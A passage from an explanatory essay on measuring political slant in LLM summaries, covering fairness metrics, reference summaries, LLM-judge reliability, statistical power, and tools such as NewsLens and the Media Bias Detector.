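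The choice is also harder when a source repeats the same points. Suppose the source is eight letters to the city instead of eight separate facts. Six letters support the cap, four because evictions fell and two because rents rose less than elsewhere. Two oppose it, one because of building permits and one because of repairs. A summary that mentions evictions, rents, permits and repairs includes two points for each side, although three-quarters of the letters support the cap. A four-point summary could match that proportion only by repeating a supporter's point and dropping an opponent's.

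Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization*, propose a measure for such cases, called Equal Coverage. For each group of documents, it estimates the chance that a random document from the group supports a random sentence in the summary. It then compares the groups with the whole collection:

unfairness = average over the groups of |coverage of all documents − coverage of the group's documents|

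In the example, every letter supports exactly one of the four points, so the chance is one in four for both supporters and opponents, and the unfairness is zero. The favorability gap applies a similar idea to facts, but it gives sensible results only if whoever lists the facts merges the repeated ones.

Li, Zhang and colleagues also distinguish an unfair summary from an unfair model. One model might overrepresent the cap's supporters in half of its summaries and the cap's opponents in the other half, while another overrepresents the supporters every time. Their summaries could be equally unfair on average, but only the second model has a systematic slant. To detect this slant, the researchers average the signed differences, so that opposite errors cancel. Almost all of the 13 models they tested tended to overrepresent some groups.

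### Thirteen models and five measures

Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, applied both the equal and the proportional rule to summaries of political news. Their dataset, FairNews, has 742 articles on 181 events, with at least one article from a left, a center and a right outlet for each event. Thirteen models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families summarized the articles on each event together. The researchers scored the summaries in five ways:

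- Neutralisation is the share of sentences with a neutral tone.
- Equal Fairness is the gap between the most and least represented of the three political leanings.
- Ratio Fairness is the distance between the mix of leanings in the articles and the mix in the summary.
- Entity Coverage is the share of the people, organizations and places in the articles that the summary mentions.
- Entity Sentiment Similarity is how closely the summary's tone toward the main ones matches the articles'.

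No model family did well on all five. The conflict between equal and proportional shares is visible in the scores of the models at either extreme, where lower is better in both columns:

| Model | Gap between leanings (equal rule) | Distance from the articles' mix (proportional rule) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.481 | 0.540 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.496 | 0.589 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.586 | 0.409 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.613 | 0.420 |

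The two models that came closest to equal shares were the farthest from the articles' proportions. However, part of this conflict must come from the measurements. For 75 of the 181 events, there were exactly three articles, one of each leaning, so equal shares and proportional shares were the same, a third for each leaning. The researchers measured equality by applying a classifier to separate sentences, but they measured proportions by applying it to the whole summary, and the two methods can give different results for the same text.

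Huang and colleagues also tested the models on sets with equal numbers of left, center and right articles. A balanced summary would have a center share of about 0.33, but the models' averages ranged from 0.041 to 0.223. The researchers conclude that models underrepresent centrist perspectives.

This conclusion is doubtful because the researchers labeled the articles by outlet but the summaries with a classifier, and the center share could have fallen because of that change in method. Center reports also tend to contain facts that other outlets report, and nothing marks those facts as centrist in a combined summary. Kennedy and colleagues got the opposite result with a different judge, which labeled most of the unsuccessful partisan summaries as center.

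Ten of the 13 models produced more right-leaning than left-leaning content according to the FairNews classifier, whereas the older models that Vijay and colleagues tested leaned Democratic. The studies differ in their models, articles and references, so neither result refutes the other. Still, anyone who reports that default summaries lean one way has to specify the reference they were compared with.

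Huang and colleagues tried four prompts meant to make the summaries fairer. The most consistent one gave step-by-step instructions to represent several sides and acknowledge when an article was one-sided. The prompts had little effect on the summaries' tone toward people and organizations. In all three model families, they also made the summaries mention fewer of these people and organizations, so a prompt that asks for balance can make a summary less complete.

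In another test, the largest model in each family chose the fairest of the family's summaries. The criteria were fair coverage of all viewpoints, labeled "equal representation", and emphasis that matched the sources, labeled "proportional representation". With a source like the six-and-two example, no summary could fully meet both criteria, so the model had to favor one without guidance on which. This method improved some of Gemma's scores but made most of the others worse. It improved some of Llama's scores and left Qwen's largely unchanged.

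### A written standard

A written definition can replace the reference text altogether. Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, used one to compare articles about 1,394 politicians in Wikipedia and in Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's model Grok. Their definition has eight points based on Wikipedia's neutrality policy. A neutral article should:

1. present all significant viewpoints fairly and proportionally
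2. avoid taking sides
3. use factual, non-persuasive language
4. distinguish facts from opinions
5. avoid exaggerating fringe views
6. avoid stating seriously contested claims as facts
7. avoid judgmental language
8. keep an even, impartial tone

Four judge models rated each article on a scale from strongly biased against the politician to strongly biased in favor. All four had the same definition, but Claude rated 25 percent of the articles neutral and DeepSeek rated 86.9 percent neutral. The definition evidently does not specify how much bias an article can contain and still count as neutral.

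The judges agreed much more on comparisons. All four, including Grok, rated Wikipedia's articles neutral more often than Grokipedia's. A written standard may therefore be more useful for ranking two summaries than for deciding whether either one is neutral.

The researchers also repeated the ratings for 100 pairs of articles without the definition, and the judges gave the same rating 86 percent of the time. Vlahos and colleagues take this as evidence that the definition did not unfairly favor Wikipedia. The agreement could also mean that the models had learned something like Wikipedia's policy in training, in which case the policy would still influence their ratings without the definition in the prompt.

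An encyclopedia's standard doesn't apply directly to summaries, because an encyclopedia article should represent the significant views on its subject, while a summary should represent its source. An accurate summary of the landlords' press release would fail the first of the eight points, because passing would require adding views that the press release doesn't contain.

There are also philosophical reasons to doubt that any definition could capture everything people mean by neutrality. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) recounts John Rawls's argument that three kinds of neutrality can't all hold at once. In a summary, procedural neutrality would mean applying the same rules to both sides, neutrality of aim would mean not trying to help either, and neutrality of effect would mean not helping either in practice. A summarizer could select facts about the rent cap by an impartial rule and still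 leave most readers opposed to the cap. Rawls considered neutrality of effect impossible. It would also be a strange goal for a summary, since some facts should change readers' minds.

Fisher and colleagues add that the middle of the political spectrum is itself a position. A summary halfway between the pro-cap and anti-cap ones might suggest keeping the cap but loosening it, which some people support and others reject. They conclude that developers should aim to approximate neutrality, following the philosopher Joseph Raz's view that neutrality can be a matter of degree. This supports using several imperfect references and checking whether they agree.

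### A reference for each side

Researchers can use one reference summary for each side instead of a single neutral one. Deas and McKeown (2025), in *Summarization of Opinionated Political Documents with Varied Perspectives*, built such a dataset from The Flip Side, a publication that summarizes left and right opinion on US controversies. The dataset has 907 topics, each with about ten passages from opinion articles and a one-sentence summary for each side. A model receives all the passages mixed together and has to write both summaries.

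This avoids having to find a midpoint, which may not exist. In the dataset's example about the Hollywood strike, the summary for the left is about artificial intelligence threatening workers' jobs, while the one for the right blames Hollywood's troubles on its embrace of left-wing politics. The two summaries address different questions, so no position lies halfway between them.

A pair of references also suits tests of an assigned viewpoint. A pro-cap summary should resemble the supporters' case, and comparing it with the supporters' reference can show whether the model has exaggerated that case or left out its main reason. Comparing it with the opponents' reference shows which of their points it omits. However, the summaries in this dataset describe what each side argues, while a conditioned summary may state the same arguments without attribution, as in "The cap protects tenants" instead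 of "The left argues that the cap protects tenants."

Reference summaries can be worse than the summaries they are used to judge. Six political science students rated 80 sets of summaries on how accurately they conveyed each side's stance, the subject and intensity of that stance, the reasoning behind it, and how far the side's members agreed. They rated GPT-4o's summaries above the human-written references on all five, and the gap was largest on reasoning (2.9 compared with 1.8). The references were about half as long, which left little room for reasons. The reference on Amy Coney Barrett's appointment to the Supreme Court says only that the right applauds it. A model's summary that explained why would differ from this reference without being slanted.

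Two references also leave out anyone who belongs to neither side. A tenant who wants the cap to cover only large landlords would not appear in either summary of the rent-cap dispute. Deas and McKeown acknowledge that left and right may not cover the full range of political views.

### When departing from the reference is a fault

Whether it is wrong for a summary to differ from a reference depends on what the user asked for and what readers know. If a tenants' union publishes a pro-cap summary under its own name, readers can expect advocacy. A model asked to write that summary would fail at the task if it returned a neutral one.

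The same summary would be misleading on a city's information page, even though every sentence in it is true, because readers there have no reason to suspect that facts are missing. This also applies to a chatbot whose operator has given it a viewpoint without telling users, and to a model that has acquired one from its training data.

One remedy, which Fisher and colleagues call output transparency, is to label a biased text as biased instead of trying to make it neutral. They say this supports users' freedom to choose what they read, but warn that the label doesn't remove the harm the text can do. The label also has to stay with the text, because someone who is emailed a pro-cap summary that a campaign worker requested may not know it is biased.

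A summary that follows a requested viewpoint is harder to judge when it leaves out a decisive fact. In the Swiss deportation case, both models' defense summaries failed to mention that the court rejected the man's request. A lawyer who asks for a defense summary expects one-sided arguments but does not expect to be misled about who won.

One argument for simply doing what the user asks is that the user has the right to decide. Fisher and colleagues point out that people may prefer a model that expresses an opinion, and that attempts at neutrality can seem like censorship. A user who wants the other side can ask for it, and people don't expect a campaign leaflet to include the opponents' best argument.

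Requiring certain facts would also give someone the power to choose them. An economist might consider the fall in building permits decisive, while a tenants' lawyer might consider the fall in evictions decisive. If a model had to mention permits in every pro-cap summary but could omit evictions from anti-cap summaries, the requirement would be slanted against the cap.

The case for a minimum of facts is that people usually ask for a summary because they haven't read the source. Even if they know that a summary is pro-cap, they don't know what it leaves out. If the report had also mentioned a court ruling that struck down the cap, a campaign worker whose summary omitted the ruling might go to a debate and defend a rule that no longer existed. Including one sentence about the ruling would prevent this harm to the user whose request the model was following.

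The argument for requiring a minimum set of facts is stronger if the set is narrow. It could cover facts such as the outcome of a case or whether a law is still in force, and apply to both sides. The test for misleading omissions that Li, Wu and colleagues used on news previews is a reasonable guide, and leaving out the court ruling would clearly be misleading by that test. The fall in building permits is a point in the argument over the cap, so an advocate could leave it out.

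A model could also leave the requested summary as it is and give the user the decisive fact in a separate note. The user could then decide whether to mention the ruling. But people who later read only the summary would miss the fact, so a summary meant for publication should include it.

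## How to measure slant against the reference, and where the measurement errs

Two teams using the same reference summary could disagree about slant if one counts missing facts and the other asks a model to label the summary. The procedure below starts by counting facts, as Cho and colleagues did for court decisions, and adds checks for the effects of length, chance and errors by the judge model.

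### The procedure, step by step

1. List the facts in the source before reading any summary. A list drawn from the summaries would lack any fact that all of them left out. Merge repeated facts and split compound ones, so that a summary either includes an item or doesn't.
2. Label each fact as favorable, unfavorable or neutral to one side. At least two people with different politics should do this separately. If they disagree, as they might about tenants moving less often (F3), calculate the results both ways.
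3. Have the model write several summaries from each viewpoint and several with no viewpoint, all at the same length. The prompts should differ only in the viewpoint and should not mention which facts to include.
4. Remove any label that gives away the viewpoint, shuffle the summaries, and check each one for every fact on the list.
5. Calculate the favorability gaps. Comparing a summary with the neutral reference shows which facts it drops and adds. Comparing it with the default summaries shows how much of the gap comes from the viewpoint.
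6. Score framing using only the facts that both summaries include.
7. Score the sources separately, by their order, their space and the verbs that introduce them.
8. Have people check a sample of the fact matches for each side, to estimate how often the judge model is wrong.

Length has to match because it limits how slanted a selection can be. A summary that includes six of the rent-cap report's twelve facts could include all four favorable facts and no unfavorable ones, for a gap of 1. A summary that includes ten would have at least two unfavorable facts, so its gap could not exceed 0.5.

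The viewpoint is hidden because labels can influence judges. In *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026), LLM judges scored identical texts differently depending on the author named in the label. Claude scored a text about chess 0.77 points higher when the label credited a rival model. This and other early results came from only four texts, but a follow-up with 90 texts written by language models found similar patterns. The study did not test political labels, though a label such as "pro-cap summary" seems at least as likely to affect a judge as an author's name.

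For framing, a rater can compare two wordings of the same fact, without knowing which summary each came from, and choose the one more favorable to the cap. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of how models treat countries in conflict, uses a similar comparison. Its judge model reads a pair of responses and scores five kinds of bias from 0 to 3. It must support each score with quotations from both responses, so that a person can check the score quickly.

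### Measuring the rent-cap summaries

Compared with the neutral summary, the pro-cap one drops U2 and N3 and adds F3 and F4, which raises the gap from 0 to 0.75. That comparison doesn't show how much of the change the viewpoint caused. Suppose the model writes five summaries of each kind, with these results:

| Viewpoint | Gaps in five runs | Average | Difference from default |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0.25, 0, −0.25, 0.25 | 0.05 | |
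| Pro-cap | 0.75, 0.5, 0.75, 0.5, 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Anti-cap | −0.5, −0.25, −0.5, −0.75, −0.5 | −0.50 | −0.55 |

This model leans slightly toward the cap by default, which is why the last column differs from the averages.

The original pro-cap summary shares four facts with the neutral one (F1, F2, U1 and N2) and words them identically, so it has no slant in wording. The only difference in framing is that it puts the fall in building permits last instead of fourth. Neither summary names a speaker, so there are no sources to score.

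### When the judge model misses a fact

Suppose a judge model correctly detects a fact that is in the summary with probability s, and wrongly reports a fact that is absent with probability f. The inclusion rate it measures is then:

measured rate = s × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

If s and f are the same for both sides, subtracting the unfavorable rate from the favorable one gives:

measured gap = (s − f) × true gap

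With s = 0.9 and f = 0.05, the pro-cap summary's gap of 0.75 becomes about 0.64. Such errors make a slant look smaller but don't reverse it. A researcher who has estimated s and f from a hand-checked sample can correct for them by dividing the measured gap by s − f.

Errors that differ between the sides are worse, because they can create a gap where none exists. Suppose a summary includes half of each side's facts, and the judge detects 95 percent of the included favorable facts but 85 percent of the included unfavorable ones. If the judge mistakenly marks missing facts as included equally often on both sides, the measured gap is 0.95 × 0.5 − 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.05. That is larger than any gap for facts in the Swiss court study.

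Such a difference could easily arise when a summary has a viewpoint. A pro-cap summary might state the fall in evictions plainly but reduce the fall in permits to "despite a quieter building sector". A strict judge might not count that as the same fact, and the softened wording would then be recorded as an omission.

Comparing the summary with default summaries removes this false gap only if both include the same share of facts. If the default includes 60 percent of each side's facts and the conditioned summary includes 40 percent, the same judge would measure a false gap of 0.06 for the default and 0.04 for the conditioned summary. The viewpoint would seem to have shifted the selection by −0.02, though it had only made the summary less complete. The differences between opposing roles in the Swiss study were about this size. Its human raters scored each summary's overall coverage, not individual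 matches, so their ratings can't be used to estimate s or f.

Mistakes in labeling the facts also shrink the gap. If both sides have the same number of facts and a share e of each side's facts is labeled as the other side's, the gap is multiplied by 1 − 2e. With one label in ten wrong, a gap of 0.75 becomes 0.6. The matching errors from the first example reduce it further, to 0.51.

### How many articles a test needs

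A model's choices vary by chance, so even a perfect judge would measure a different gap each time. The standard error is the typical size of this variation. If each fact has a 50 percent chance of inclusion, independently of the others, and each side has four facts, the standard error for one article is:

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 4 + 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 4) ≈ 0.35

A single article can reveal only a very large slant. Of the 924 ways to choose six facts from the rent-cap report, 38 have a gap of 0.75 or more, so a model that picked facts at random would produce a summary at least as favorable to the cap as the pro-cap one about once in 24 tries.

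Averaging over independent articles divides the standard error by the square root of their number, so for 200 articles it is about 0.025. Researchers usually look for an effect of at least two standard errors, so 200 articles are just about enough to detect a true gap of 0.05. Detecting a gap of 0.02 would take about 1,250 articles. Sources with more facts require fewer articles, because with 20 facts on each side the standard error for one article is only 0.16.

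These figures assume that the articles are independent. Two hundred reports on the same ten events would provide much less information, because reports on the same event share most of their facts. Writing more summaries of each article averages out the model's random choices, but it can't show whether the result would hold for other articles.

### What each instrument can detect

Counting facts takes a lot of work, so most researchers use something faster.

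| Instrument | Fact selection | Framing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact matching | Shows which facts are missing | Detects none | Depends on the fact list and on who labeled it |
| Trained classifier | Mixes it with framing in one score | Mixes it with selection | Can fail on texts unlike those it learned from |
| Word list | Can't tell an omitted fact from a reworded one | Detects listed words, but not order or implication | May count a topic's ordinary vocabulary as slant |
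| LLM judge giving one label | Mixes it with framing | Mixes it with selection | Gives no reason for the label and may have its own bias |

None of these methods measures source foregrounding well. Fact matching can help if the list of facts records who said what. With a classifier or judge, a speaker's name may affect the result without anyone noticing.

Asking a judge for several scores may not solve the problem. *Inference-Time Mitigation of Adversarial Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) had Qwen3-32B rate summaries from 1 to 5 on four qualities, including information coverage and political neutrality. The neutrality score depends on whether the summary endorses partisan views. The pro-cap summary endorses nothing and covers as many facts as the neutral one, so it could score well on both qualities despite its gap of 0.75. The study left a comparison with human experts to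 future work.

### A center that depends on the instrument

Kennedy and colleagues found that summaries drifted to the center, while Huang and colleagues found that centrist content was scarce. One study assigned models viewpoints and the other asked for ordinary summaries of several articles, but much of the conflict could come from how the studies measured the center.

Huang and colleagues' classifier was trained on a collection of articles with AllSides labels, and Kennedy and colleagues used the same collection to test their judge, Gemini 3 Pro. The judge's agreement with the labels was only 0.205, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The classifier was trained on whole articles, but for one of their measures Huang and colleagues applied it to single sentences, which often contain no sign of a political side.

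An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a text is exactly one-third left, one-third center and one-third right, and two instruments label its parts:

| | Center parts labeled center | Partisan parts labeled center | Measured center share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument A | 30% | 10% | 17% |
| Instrument B | 90% | 40% | 57% |

In the same text, the center seems to have almost disappeared when measured with instrument A but seems dominant when measured with instrument B. Instrument A's result is within the 4 to 22 percent that Huang and colleagues reported for balanced sets of articles, so their models could have represented the center fairly.

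Huang and colleagues' measure of proportions also wrongly treats the classifier's confidence as a share of the text. A classifier can be 70 percent confident that a summary leans right without 70 percent of the text being right-leaning.

Researchers could check for both problems by also running the instrument on the source articles. If it labels only 17 percent of the articles in a balanced set as center, the same figure for the summaries is not evidence of slant. Running both instruments on the same summaries would show how much of the disagreement comes from the models.

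### Whether LLM judges agree with people

People often disagree about political lean, which limits how well any judge can match them. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), three people and three LLM judges rated the stance of 200 model responses. The average correlation was 0.77 between two people's ratings and 0.79 between two LLM judges' ratings. Two people gave exactly the same rating 54.5 percent of the time and put the response on the same side 75.9 percent of the time.

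Agreement was lower in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, where the average score of three judges correlated at 0.63 with the average rating of three people. The test was deliberately hard, because the 100 responses came from the part of the experiment where the judges disagreed most. The human raters were volunteers from the researchers' lab. Xia and colleagues' check of their ideology labels was even less independent, because the one person who did it had also labeled training data for the classifier.

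Judges can also agree with one another and still be wrong. *PoliticsBench* (2026) used three judges with different political leanings, whose agreement was between 0.84 and 0.91. It tested them on one clearly left-leaning, one clearly right-leaning and one balanced response. On a scale where positive numbers are left, the average scores were 50.1, −62.3 and 15.5. All three judges therefore placed the balanced response almost a third of the way from zero to the left-leaning one. Only one balanced text was tested, and it may have leaned slightly left, but averaging the three judges would not have revealed an error they shared.

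A judge's own politics don't reliably predict which way it will err. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) cites a study in which GPT-4's classifications of news sources had a slight left-leaning skew compared with people's. In *PoliticsBench*, even the judge furthest to the left scored the balanced text as left-leaning, although one might expect such a judge to mistake left-leaning text for neutral.

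Comparing conditioned summaries with default ones cancels out a judge's error if the error is the same for every text, but not if the judge detects one side's slant more easily than the other's, as Gemini 3 Pro may have done in Kennedy and colleagues' experiment.

The choice of judge can also change the size of a result without changing its direction. In Vlahos and colleagues' study, Wikipedia's lead over Grokipedia in neutral ratings was 19.5 percentage points when Claude was the judge and 4.4 when Grok was. The four judges gave the same rating to only 24 percent of the articles, though their ratings were within one point of each other 88 percent of the time. Vlahos and colleagues did not compare these ratings with people's, so the study doesn't show which judge was closest to human ratings.

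*Poli-Bias* checks its judge more thoroughly. The main judge is a Claude model, and the study tests no other Anthropic model, so the judge never scores its own family. A second judge, from another company, ranked the models consistently with the first, and hiding the countries' names changed little. Two people also rated 50 pairs of responses without seeing the judges' scores, and their ratings agreed reasonably well. Hiding names would be less effective for the rent cap, because a judge could still associate "evictions" with one side and "building permits" with the other.

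### NewsLens and the facts both sides miss

Comparing a pro-cap summary with an anti-cap one can't reveal a fact that both leave out. NewsLens, which Bose introduced in May 2026, tries to find such facts by having a model read the same article as a progressive analyst and as a conservative one, without showing either persona the other's answer. Two more prompts check the facts and look for propaganda techniques. A final prompt combines the results into an "omission map", which lists what each reading misses and what both miss.

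This is a useful idea, but the system has no list of facts to compare the readings with. The model has to use its general knowledge to suggest what is missing, and its suggestions may be irrelevant or false. For a summary, a list of the source's facts solves this problem.

Bose also measures how far apart the two readings are:

divergence = 1 − (words in both readings ÷ words in either reading)

The divergence score is 0 if the readings use the same words and 1 if they share none. It doesn't account for meaning, as Bose acknowledges. "The cap protects tenants" and "The rule shields renters" share one of seven distinct words, so their score is 0.86 even though they make the same point.

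The validation of Bose's system is weak. Bose ran it on 15 articles about Kashmir, Gaza, climate policy and Ukraine, mainly with a 3-billion-parameter model, and reports no human check of the omission maps. Differences between left, center and right outlets were not statistically significant. The paper reports an average divergence of 0.89 for the six articles from conservative outlets, but the scores it lists for those articles average 0.76.

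Bose's main finding about shared omissions may have been copied from the prompt. Bose reports that articles on Kashmir consistently lacked independent verification of casualty figures and any discussion of long-term diplomatic prospects. The final prompt contains an example answer, also about Kashmir, that lists the same two items as missing from both readings, and a small model could easily have copied them.

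One of Bose's tests also suggests that the divergence scores are unstable. Bose repeated the analysis of four articles without the propaganda prompt. According to the paper, the two analysts never receive that prompt's output, so removing it should not affect how much their readings diverge. Yet the divergence for an Al Jazeera article rose from 0.22 to 0.86. Random variation between runs fits the described design better than Bose's explanation that the propaganda results had been moderating the readings.

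### The Media Bias Detector

The Media Bias Detector avoids needing a neutral reference by comparing news outlets with one another. *Media Bias Detector* (Wang, Haider and colleagues, 2025) introduced it as a public website. *The Media Bias Detector* (Haider, Tohidi and colleagues, 2026) describes its data, which include more than 140,000 articles that ten outlets published in 2024. Haider, Tohidi and colleagues decline to score articles or outlets for bias, because that would require an unbiased version to compare them with.

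The system records each outlet's home page five times a day and collects the most prominent articles. GPT-4o labels each article's topic, its tone and its lean toward Republicans or Democrats. The share of attention an outlet gives to a topic can then serve as a measure of selection. In 2024, for example, the outlets published more than four times as many articles on who was winning the presidential race as on all the policy topics combined.

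The system also measures which facts outlets report. It groups articles about the same event, then converts each sentence that GPT-4o labeled as factual into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It groups sentences with a similarity of at least 0.8 and treats each group as one fact. The website shows which outlets reported each fact and how they worded it.

The same method could compare viewpoints instead of outlets. Researchers would pool and group the sentences from pro-cap, anti-cap and default summaries, then see which groups lack sentences from one viewpoint. They would also have to include the source's sentences, or a fact that every summary omitted would not appear in any group.

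Haider and colleagues validated most of the labels carefully. Three doctoral students in communication independently rated the lean of 50 articles. The average correlation was 0.76 between two students and 0.80 between GPT-4o and a student. When the researchers ran the same prompt five times, the ratings correlated at 0.99, so they are stable but could still be biased. Three annotators sorted one day's 791 headlines into events, and their agreement with the system was 0.92.

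However, the reported checks did not cover how sentences were grouped into facts, the step that matters most for omissions. If two outlets word a fact very differently, the similarity could fall below 0.8, and one of them would seem to have left it out. A lower threshold might treat "evictions fell" and "evictions rose" as the same fact.

The researchers also chose not to label the lean of single sentences because such ratings seemed unreliable. That is a reason to be cautious about political labels on one-line summaries and about Huang and colleagues' use of a classifier on separate sentences.

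A summary may seem to lean differently from its article partly because it is shorter. Haider and colleagues found that headlines leaned more Republican than the articles below them. They argue that the headlines' brevity is not the cause, because tone did not shift in the same way. But brevity could affect judgments of lean without affecting judgments of tone.

Wang and colleagues' earlier checks were less strict. Their annotators judged whether GPT's answers were reasonable, which makes agreement more likely than labeling the articles from scratch. Wang and colleagues also interviewed 13 experts and surveyed 150 news consumers, but asked about the website's usefulness, not its accuracy.

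Wang and colleagues acknowledge that GPT models tend to associate climate change and women's health care with Democrats, and immigration and crime with Republicans, regardless of what an article argues. They trust differences between articles on the same event more than individual labels. Most of this effect should cancel out between summaries of the same article, but a pro-cap summary that gives more space to evictions could still be labeled Democratic just because of its subject.
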